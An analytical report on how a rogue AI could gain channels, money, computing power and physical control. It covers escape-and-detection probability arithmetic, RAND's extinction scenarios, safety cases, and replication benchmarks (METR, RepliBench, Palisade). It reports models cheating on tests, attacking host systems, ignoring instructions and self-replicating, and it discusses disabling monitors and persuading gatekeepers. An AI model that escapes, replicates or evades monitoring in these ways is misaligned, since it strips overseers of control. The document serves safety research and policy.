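The plan Karnofsky describes relies on several channels that Timothy B. Lee thinks would be slow or conspicuous, especially factories and military equipment. Karnofsky's argument is most persuasive about money, software and computing power, which a digital workforce can produce or buy without building anything physical.

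### Existing channels, new channels and gifts

These writers rely on three claims which are easy to run together.

One claim is that the channels an AI already has are enough to do the harm. The remote-worker comparison is an example. Whether the claim is true depends mostly on the harm in question. An email account is enough for fraud, and an agent that already operates a power grid could cause a blackout, but neither is obviously enough to cause human extinction.

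Another claim is that an AI could obtain channels nobody meant it to have, by persuading a gatekeeper, exploiting a security flaw or hiring someone. This claim depends much more on the system's abilities and the quality of the defences. It is also the claim that sandboxes and identity checks address most directly.

The remaining claim is that people will open the channels themselves, because useful agents need them. This doesn't require the AI to be clever or even disobedient. Stein measured a shift towards action tools, which fits this claim well, but a rise in ordinary business tools doesn't show that people will also connect agents to weapons or laboratories.

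The claims also support each other, which makes the overall case harder to refute than any one of them. If people give an AI an email account, it can use the account to look for a collaborator, who can then open a bank account. But even if companies will hand out email accounts, it doesn't follow that an AI could get from there to a private army, because each further step needs its own argument.

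### The arithmetic of many routes

Much of the intuition that a capable system would find some channel comes from the number of possible routes. Suppose there are $n$ independent routes to a new channel, and each works with probability $p$. The chance that they all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a system has 100 independent routes, each with a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%. With 500 routes, it rises above 99%. Even if a defender has checked 99 of 100 routes and found them secure, the system could still succeed through the remaining one.

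This calculation allows the system to fail 99 times without consequences. Suppose instead that every attempt also carries a chance $d$ that people catch the system and stop it for good. An attempt now has three possible results. It succeeds with probability $p$, it ends in capture with probability $d$, and otherwise the system can try again. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

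$$p + p(1-p-d) + p(1-p-d)^2 + \dots = \frac{p}{p+d}.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $d = 5\%$, the chance of success is 17%, even with unlimited routes. On average, success or capture ends the process after about 17 attempts, so most of the hundred routes are never tried. The chance of success depends on the ratio of $p$ to $d$. If both fall by half, the process takes twice as long, but the chance of success is unchanged.

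The percentages are only illustrations, and nobody has measured either quantity for a superintelligent system. The useful question is which assumptions lead to 63% and which to 17%.

What happens after people catch an attempt matters most. If they only close the route the system was trying, it moves on to the next, and with a hundred routes its chance of success is still 63%. To lower the chance to 17%, they have to recognise a failed attempt for what it was and stop the system permanently. That is difficult if the attempt looks like an error agents often make, or if the company would lose money by switching the agent off.

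There may also be more than one system. If ten systems try separately, each with a 17% chance of success, and capturing one does nothing to stop the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. If the first capture leads people to shut down all ten, the chance falls back to about 17%. Karnofsky expects something closer to the first case. He imagines scattered incidents in which people catch AI systems stealing or lying, but the world doesn't give up AI. He also compares the systems to a population that avoids isolated, doomed revolts until it sees a real chance of winning. A system that waits in this way does very little that people could detect until it acts, so the detection rate in today's incidents could be a poor guide to $d$ for a more capable system.

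Treating routes as independent also usually overstates the attacker's chances, because many routes share an obstacle. Suppose a hundred routes all require an account with a cloud provider, the system has a 10% chance of getting past the identity check, and each route then works 10% of the time. Each route alone has a 1% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is only about 10%, because the identity check blocks all of them nine times out of ten.

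Finally, a channel is usually only one step in a plan. If a plan needs ten new channels, and the system has an independent 63% chance of obtaining each, it gets all ten only about 1% of the time. Although having alternatives makes each step more likely to succeed, the plan as a whole becomes less likely to succeed with every step added. The arithmetic is therefore more worrying for a theft of computing power, which may need one channel, than for a secret army, which needs many.

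In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, an essay on their report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater want defenders to deliberately exploit detection and shared obstacles. They argue that persuading people is uncertain and risks discovery, so important actions should need authorisation from several people. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one of three people, its chance of persuading all three is 0.1%. If each person has a 20% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one does is 49%.

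These figures again assume independence. One forged message from the chief executive might deceive all three, making them a single obstacle. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critical reply to the RAND report, supports the proposal but doubts that it can reliably make an AI's chance of success tiny. It also questions whether anyone could place such chains of people around every weapon, water supply and power station that an AI might use. Requiring multiple approvals seems practical for a small number of very dangerous actions but would be unworkable for an office agent's daily work.

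### What computability theory rules out

Some people think mathematics has settled the question. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. When the paper came out, the Max Planck Society announced in *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that controlling a superintelligent AI was fundamentally impossible.

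The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

Now suppose there were a perfect harm checker. Take any program $T$ with any input $I$, and build a new program that does two things in order:

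1. It runs $T$ on $I$, with no connection to the outside world.
2. If $T$ finishes, it carries out some action that is known to harm people.

The new program harms people exactly when $T$ finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether $T$ finishes, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can solve the containment problem for it in general.

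The proof is sound, but it concerns all possible programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers care about particular programs. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is clearly harmless. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that developers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That option has become less attractive because much of what people now want from agents involves running code.

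A more important limitation for this question is the definition of "containable." Alfonseca and colleagues apply the term to a machine only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed computer doesn't meet this definition because it blocks helpful actions along with harmful ones, so it doesn't need to predict anything. The firm's €2,000 payment cap works the same way, since it blocks larger payments even when they are harmless.

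The proof relies on isolation. Its first step, running $T$, is harmless only because, as Alfonseca and colleagues state, a Turing machine (the idealised computer in Turing's theory) has no contact with the outside world. If nobody could isolate a program, running $T$ might already do damage, and harm from the new program would no longer show that $T$ finishes. In its announcement, the Max Planck Society also accepts that people could wall an AI off from the internet and all other devices, though this would make it considerably less useful.

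The theorem rules out the plan of giving an AI wide access and relying on a checker that stops every harmful action and no harmless ones. Any real checker will make mistakes, though it can be designed to err towards blocking useful work or towards letting some harm through. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate solutions might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero. In a 2016 version of the paper, they also observe that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and have good practical reasons for confidence. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligent system, but note that computability theory can't settle the question.

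### When "superintelligent" answers every objection

A sceptic may feel that one side of this debate can't lose. If someone proposes a stronger sandbox, a superintelligent system finds a flaw in it. If the sandbox has no flaws, the system persuades an administrator, or all three if three have to agree. In the most extreme version of the argument, a superintelligent system will defeat any safeguard that physics allows it to defeat. Elektor Magazine's *Can We Control Superior Artificial Intelligence?* reports a talk in which Bostrom came close to this, holding that such a system would eventually manage whatever the laws of nature do not prevent. If the word "superintelligent" includes that ability, then the claim that a superintelligent system would find channels is true by definition and gives no information about any system people might build.

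One can reasonably reply that it is unfair to ask exactly how a cleverer adversary would escape. A person playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move, and it would be just as unfair to ask them for the exact sequence of moves in advance.

But that confidence depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent, because there is no winning move for a cleverer player to find. So the dispute is partly about whether a particular restriction leaves the AI a winning move. A computer under concrete, with no cables or visitors, is closer to noughts and crosses, while an agent with a browser, a bank login and thousands of people to write to is in a position much more like chess.

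Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for restrictions of the second sort in physics and mathematics. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As they assume AIvan to be more capable, they add defences for Alice and Bob, ending with a one-time pad. This is a random key at least as long as the message, which Alice and Bob share beforehand and use only once. Every message of the same length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so AIvan cannot work out the message from that text, however intelligent it is.

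But the guarantee covers only the encrypted text. Alice still has to keep the pad somewhere, and AIvan might persuade her to hand it over. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes this criticism of several safeguards in the RAND report, and notes that the Stuxnet computer worm reached machines that had no connection to outside networks. The limits are real, but most useful systems also have parts that the limits don't cover.

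One way to test these arguments is to replace "superintelligent" with a specific ability and see how much of the conclusion still follows. Karnofsky's argument holds up well, since he assumes only human-level skill and states how many copies he has in mind. The claim that companies will open channels for profit doesn't depend on superintelligence at all. The claim that an AI could take over a gatekeeper's mind through a text terminal depends on it almost entirely, and so does the plan that needs only two assistants and a laboratory. Those claims could still be true, but at present they rest on extrapolating from human persuaders and scientists to something far more capable.

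Evidence from existing software supports the claim that software restrictions will have gaps. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 study in which researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks that connect language models to other programs. Of these, 19 allowed an attacker to run code remotely. Since humans found all 20, a system would not have to be superintelligent to find more.

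## Scenario studies and official assessments of what a catastrophe requires

Escaping a sandbox through a security flaw doesn't give an agent control of physical resources such as a chemical plant or an army. To find out what else a catastrophe would take, some researchers choose a catastrophic outcome, describe how an AI might bring it about, and list what the AI would need at each step. RAND did this for human extinction in 2025.

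### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, was sceptical that AI could wipe out humanity, and formed a team with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether it could. He describes their work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a May 2025 opinion article in Scientific American. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They defined extinction as the death of every human, and asked whether an AI could cause it, without considering whether it would try.

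The resulting report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, covers nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering. The Sociable quotes it at length in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though the team analysed the scenarios and did not wargame them.

For nuclear war, the report considers a government that puts AI into its chain of command, an AI that deceives the people who can order a launch, and an AI that takes control of the weapons without authorisation. It finds no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects some people would survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

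This result is not evidence that acting only through code and online accounts would limit an AI, since it holds even for an AI that controls the whole world's nuclear arsenal. Humanity survives in this scenario because there are too few warheads to kill everyone. A war that killed billions of people would also count as a failure by the AI.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 8.1 billion people to 4,000, the death rate would have to be about 99.99995%. The team still thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves, while the infrastructure it ran on was shutting down for lack of staff.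 The team could not determine whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

In the geoengineering scenario, an AI secretly arranges the mass production of gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. The report calls this a "true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the team's own hypothesis, though it is unclear what AI would contribute. Being limited to code and online accounts matters a great deal here, because Vermeer estimates that the plan would require a few hundred million tonnes of gas. Producing that much would take factories, suppliers and a workforce, all hidden from international monitoring.

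Across the scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that the attempt fails if any of these conditions is missing. The first condition rules out accidents, but it doesn't require an AI that hates people, because a system could adopt extinction as a means to some other goal. The last condition is the most difficult for the AI. People run the power stations and data centres that all its channels depend on, so it would lose channels as it came closer to succeeding.

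### Multiplying the conditions

A plan that needs four things at once is less likely than any one of them. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, and the four are independent, the chance that all of them are met is

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625 \approx 6\%.$$

RAND puts no probabilities on the conditions, so the 50% is only an illustration. The multiplication also works only if learning that one condition holds tells you nothing about the others. Without that assumption, the formula for four conditions $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ is

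$$P(A \cap B \cap C \cap D) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \cap B)\,P(D \mid A \cap B \cap C).$$

If all we know is that each condition has a 50% chance, the joint probability could be anything from zero to 50%.

For a very capable system, the last three conditions probably go together, because the same ability would help with each of them. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes extremely capable. If it does, it meets each of those three conditions with a probability of 95%, and if it doesn't, with a probability of 5%. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three is now

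$$0.5 \times 0.95^3 + 0.5 \times 0.05^3 \approx 43\%,$$

where independence would have given 12.5%. With a separate 50% chance that the system has the objective, the total is 21%, more than three times the first answer.

One condition can also make another more or less likely. If a system persuades people to lift its restrictions, as Stix and colleagues think future systems may, its ability to persuade leads to control of physical systems. But if operators notice that a system is good at manipulating people, they may keep it away from the power grid, and the joint probability could fall below 6%.

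The probability that all four conditions hold can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, however the conditions are related. If an AI has only a 1% chance of surviving without human maintainers, it has at most a 1% chance of causing extinction in the way RAND describes, even if the other three conditions are certain. It would therefore help defenders to find one condition that stays unlikely however capable the AI becomes. Surviving without human maintainers looks like the best candidate at present, and it depends heavily on robots.

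### Catastrophes that need less

Most disasters don't need all four conditions. An agent that causes a long blackout needs control of the grid's software, but it doesn't need to want anyone dead or to outlive the engineers. The same illustrative figures give 25% for a harm that needs only two of the conditions and 50% for a harm that needs one.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, takes this point further in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, published a month after the RAND report. It argues that killing everyone directly is the wrong test, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. In the Observatory's view, an AI that had won control in a similar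 way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

The distinction between control and killing is a good one, but Rotterdam is a poor measure of how hard it is to gain control, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. The 0.01% measures how much the defenders suffered before they gave up, and leaves out the troops, aircraft and administrators the attacker needed. A rogue AI would have to get those from somewhere, the step Timothy B. Lee doubts. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people, or manipulate beliefs through the media so that nobody resisted, but admits that all this is speculative.

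The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This is a fair objection to any confident conclusion from the study. Describing a scenario in detail can show that an outcome is possible and identify a step that every version of that scenario requires. It can't rule out other ways to reach the outcome, because nobody can list every plan, and it doesn't provide a probability. Vermeer's hypothesis partly allows for this, because one good scenario would refute it but three failed ones wouldn't prove it. But three scenarios are not enough to establish that an AI needs all four conditions.

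Official assessments have run into the same lack of data. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022, Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues at RAND (2024) assessed six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Craters provide a record of past asteroid impacts, but their report, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), found the risk from AI too uncertain to say how far it was changing. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

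### A cyberattack with no known author

A rogue AI would at first have to act through computer systems. That is the starting point for Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran it to find out what a government would want to know, and to have prepared, if a rogue AI attacked.

RAND ran a two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with different participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council. By the published count, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and the rest were current or former officials. In the first turn, unidentified attackers have hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that the attackers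 are uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

The participants struggled most with working out whom to respond to. If China was behind the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do both. So a rogue AI with no weapons of its own could benefit from confusion between governments if its attack looked like somebody else's.

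The participants also wanted to switch off the affected machines but didn't know how. They thought the US government had little ability to shut down such systems selectively and would need help from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are abroad. Several suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. In the previous section's arithmetic, a rogue system was much less likely to succeed if people caught it and stopped it for good. In the exercise, people detected the attack immediately, but they took a week to identify the attacker and even then had no means of stopping it.

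The designers wrote the agents' success into the scenario, including how far they had spread, so the exercise is not evidence that AI agents could carry out such an attack. That assumption is also partly why many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The findings about the government's preparations are more useful, because they don't depend on how the attackers got in. Participants also named some measures that would help regardless of who was behind the attack, such as backup systems for critical infrastructure and plans to isolate compromised data centres.

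### Whether robots replace human hands

According to the RAND extinction report, an AI would need either human help or "generally capable robotics" to use pathogens. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, consider what would follow if such robots became common. They are concerned about combining machines that can move around and handle objects with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

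A robot is a computer with motors, so whoever controls the software also controls the motors. Millions of robots are already in use, counting self-driving cars, drones and household machines. Vermeer and colleagues worry that a single software update could give an attacker control of such fleets, whether the attacker is a criminal, a hostile state or a rogue AI. The targets they consider include the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which account for a third of American container shipping capacity.

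Robots that share software also share its flaws, so an attacker is more likely to hijack all of them or none. If a thousand robots each have an independent 1% chance of being hijacked, an attacker gets about ten and almost never more than thirty. If all thousand run the same software and there is a 1% chance that it contains a usable flaw, the attacker usually gets none, but one time in a hundred gets the whole fleet. The average is ten in both cases, but an army would have much more trouble with a thousand robots acting together than police would have with ten stray ones.

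The damage a hijacked robot can do depends on its body, so a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, skilled manipulation and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. Onboard computing power matters because a robot without it has to get its instructions over a network, and somebody can cut the connection. They recommend applying the principle of least privilege to hardware by giving each robot only what its task needs. Physical limits of this kind have an advantage over most software restrictions, because a robot without arms can't pick something up whatever instructions it receives.

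Companies want general-purpose humanoid robots because one machine can do many jobs, but that versatility also makes them dangerous. Vermeer and colleagues would ban weaponised general-purpose robots with AGI from all civilian use, but they doubt that broader bans would work. Governments would have to agree that the restrictions were worth the economic cost, inspectors would have to check enormous numbers of machines, and manufacturers could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Some milder rules look more practical, such as allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station.

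Robots can already replace human hands for single physical acts in some places. An agent that controls a self-driving lorry, for example, doesn't need a driver. Keeping an AI running without people is a far larger job, because robots would have to repair power lines, replace failed servers, make spare parts and mend one another. Vermeer and colleagues think somebody could plausibly build a generally capable robot in the near future, but they report that experts don't agree on when AGI will arrive, and one such robot would fall far short of a self-sustaining industry. In the meantime, an AI that needs physical work done would probably find it easier to hire people, as the Observatory suggests.

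Robots could make people more vulnerable well before they could replace them. If machines have taken over technicians' work, there may be too few trained people left to repair the infrastructure after an attack. Widespread robots could also give an AI both control of physical systems and a way to survive without human maintainers. Two of RAND's four conditions would then be nearly a single condition, which would weaken the earlier argument from multiplication.

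### Counting channels in a risk assessment

Company and government risk assessments have mostly focused on what an AI system is able and inclined to do. Stix and colleagues propose starting with what surrounds the system, because researchers disagree about which abilities matter. They add a third factor to affordances and permissions, the deployment context, which they define as the environment a system works in and the job it does there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and an AI in the same army's targeting system share an environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context.

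Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and if complexity and lack of time make it likely to set off further failures. They name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. The assessor first decides whether the context is high-stakes and looks for failures that could spread between connected systems. The assessor then asks, of each affordance, whether the task needs it and what else it would allow. Permission to create cloud accounts, for example, might let a system allocate computing power to itself or extend its own privileges. Stix and colleagues would refuse some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

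Stix and colleagues think that as pressure to loosen such restrictions grows, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access to cause loss of control, or could obtain the access for itself. A catalyst, which could be a misaligned system or just a malfunction, would then be enough to cause the disaster. These requirements are much less demanding than RAND's, which include an objective, because Stix and colleagues also consider disasters that people could eventually contain.

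The words "or could obtain" make the definition hard to apply. An assessor can list the channels a system has today, but the list may look reassuring until the system acquires another. That part of the definition looks less hypothetical now than when Stix and colleagues published in November 2025, because in the incidents of summer 2026 agents gained access that nobody had given them.

Stix and colleagues go on to argue that once society is in this state, most paths lead to loss of control sooner or later. Whether this is true depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to 39% over 50 years and 95% over 300. If the risk starts at 1% and better safeguards halve it every year, the total never rises above about 2%. Stix and colleagues do allow for continual defence through monitoring, control measures and emergency plans, but they don't estimate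 how fast such measures might reduce the risk. Their argument is convincing as a warning against failing to improve safeguards, but much less convincing as a prediction that control will be lost.

They also cite the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an apparent consensus that AI at the time was not capable enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement predates the 2026 incidents and the models involved, so it offers little reassurance about current systems. The incidents don't clearly refute it either, because the report limits "loss of control" to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes cases where people lose the ability to reliably direct a model. An agent that ignores its instructions could arguably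 meet that definition even if somebody switches it off an hour later.

### Containment in a safety case

In some safety-critical industries, an operator has to make a safety case before using a dangerous system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to supply the argument and the evidence for it, even if nobody has yet found a fault in the system.

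Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI developer might use to show that a system is safe. Two of these are that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe and that the control measures around it are strong enough. Limited channels count as a control measure rather than an inability, because a model's channels can change while its abilities stay the same. A safety case that relies on them therefore needs evidence that the limits will stay in place, including when the developer adds a new tool or a customer connects the model to another system.

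In the summer of 2026, it became harder to argue that AI models are unable to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, responded to an incident in which the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The company described its work as strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment together, at every stage of training. Including training matters because a safety case that begins at public release would not cover anything an agent does while its developer is still training or testing it.

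OpenAI's actions also suggest that it didn't regard containment as enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During that time it hardened its research environments and had testers attack them. It kept its largest planned training run on hold partly to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It would not have needed that evidence if a good enough sandbox were sufficient.

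The chance that several safeguards all fail can be estimated by multiplying probabilities, as with RAND's four conditions. Suppose a disaster requires containment, monitoring and alignment all to fail, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, or 0.1%. But if an agent that has escaped its sandbox can reach and disable the monitoring system half the time, monitoring fails in 55% of escapes and the chance of disaster rises to 0.55%. A misaligned agent may also try harder to escape, which would raise the chance further. To claim the lower figure, a developer would have to show that the monitor runs somewhere an escaped agent can't reach.

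## Tests of whether models can obtain accounts, money and computers

An agent that has escaped its sandbox usually still runs on its developer's computers and through its developer's accounts. If the developer notices, it can shut the agent down. To keep running without the developer, the agent would need other computers, money to pay for them, and accounts to hold the money and rent the computers.

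To run a language model at a useful speed, a computer needs enough fast memory to hold the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights anybody can download, on two server-grade graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A rogue AI could use hardware like that only if somebody paid for it or if the AI took over somebody else's.

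Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe the stages by which an agent could become independent. At first a sponsor supplies everything, and revoking the agent's credentials is enough to stop it. The agent can fund itself once its expected revenue covers its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

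The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and retrying failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition is still easy to stop if it depends on one host, or on one account that required proof of identity. Qu and colleagues think it could overcome this weakness only by setting up copies faster than people remove them ($\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$).

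Even then, it may not survive. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.5 new copies a week, and people remove copies at a rate of 0.3 per copy per week. The number of copies tends to grow, but a line that starts from one copy still has a $0.3/0.5 = 60\%$ chance of dying out, because one early removal can end it. With ten copies at the start, the chance falls to $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This assumes people have to find the copies one by one. If all ten rent their machines through the same account, the provider can remove them together by closing that account.

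### The first tests, in 2023

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues ran the best-known early tests of these abilities in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They worked at the organisation now called METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which models make money, turn it into computing power, install copies of themselves on new machines, and change approach when something fails. They built four simple agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks.

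| Task | Agents that completed it, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 |
| Find a fact on Wikipedia | 2 |
| List the BBC's most-read articles | 1 |
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | 0 |
| Install a language model on a rented server | 0 |
| Six other tasks, including a phishing attack on a volunteer | 0 |

In total, the agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, mostly on tasks that have little to do with independence. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet but got stuck working out how to access its credentials. Another rented a large server and copied some relevant code onto it, but got no further.

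The agents also often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so Kinniment and colleagues supplied accounts for most tasks instead of testing this step. In one run, an agent tried to sign up with two web-hosting companies. A security check deterred it at the first, and it kept clicking the wrong part of the page at the second.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own. They stressed that the result did not establish an upper limit on what the same models could do with better software around them or further training. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-4o, a later model, that it scored 0% over 100 trials on similar replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps.

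### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, introduced a larger set of tests. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests leading models. Its researchers started from the outcome, a model that spreads copies of itself across the internet, and worked backwards to the abilities this would take. They ended up with 20 families of tasks in four groups:

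- Obtaining weights: getting a model's weights out of a protected environment.
- Obtaining resources: for instance opening a cloud account, sending a cryptocurrency payment or passing an identity check.
- Replicating onto compute: installing a working copy on other machines, in some tasks one that can make further copies.
- Persistence: keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control.

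The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. These scores are easy to misread, because they count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the score passes 50% when

$$1-(1-p)^{10} > 0.5, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 6.7\%.$$

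An agent could therefore fail nine out of ten attempts and still pass. Whether ten attempts is fair depends on the step. An agent that botches a software installation loses some time, but a bank that has rejected one dubious application may examine the next more closely.

The models did well where a service had a clearly defined interface. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check completely, and AISI concluded that without human help models would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system. The models also struggled to get weights past the more realistic defences and to set up agents that would keep running. AISI predicted that later models would soon score substantially higher on the identity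 check.

RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately. A model that can't do an indispensable step probably can't replicate, but one that can do every step in isolation may still fail to do them in order. Some of the failures also had little to do with ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. A model that fails for such reasons might succeed on another occasion, so these failures are weaker evidence of inability than they seem.

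### From under 5% to over 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results over time for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to them. AISI thought they were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously.

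A 60% success rate across these tests does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. An agent that always succeeded on seven of the eleven families and never on the other four would score 64%, but it would never replicate if any of those four were indispensable. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

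Much of the uncertainty comes from the simulated services. Where possible, AISI used imitations of payment processors and cloud providers, including the email and text-message steps in opening an Amazon cloud account. A simulated provider typically checks an applicant only once, whereas a real one can review the account a week later, compare it with known frauds, freeze a payment or change its sign-up process after an attack. Opening a simulated account is therefore weak evidence that an agent could keep a real one.

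Tests against imitation services can also underestimate what an agent could do. Real services vary in how careful they are, and a rogue system needs only one careless provider, so an agent that fails against a single imitation might still get past a real service. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which error is larger.

Cheating makes the scores even harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that cheating in its cybersecurity tests could make models look more capable than they are. Some models searched online for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the target, including the one that hosted the model. METR (2026) had a similar problem when it tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success,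 and METR trusted neither number. Neither set of tests measured replication, but a test with a simulated bank has the same weakness. An agent that exploits a bug in the simulation gets credit for opening an account, even though no real bank has that bug. The agent has also shown that it can exploit software bugs, which might be just as worrying.

### Taking computers without buying them

AISI's figures only cover models up to 2025. In the most informative published test of 2026 models, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed agents to break into a server and install a working language model there, along with the program that runs it as an agent. An agent that can do this doesn't need money or a cloud account.

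| Model | Release | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

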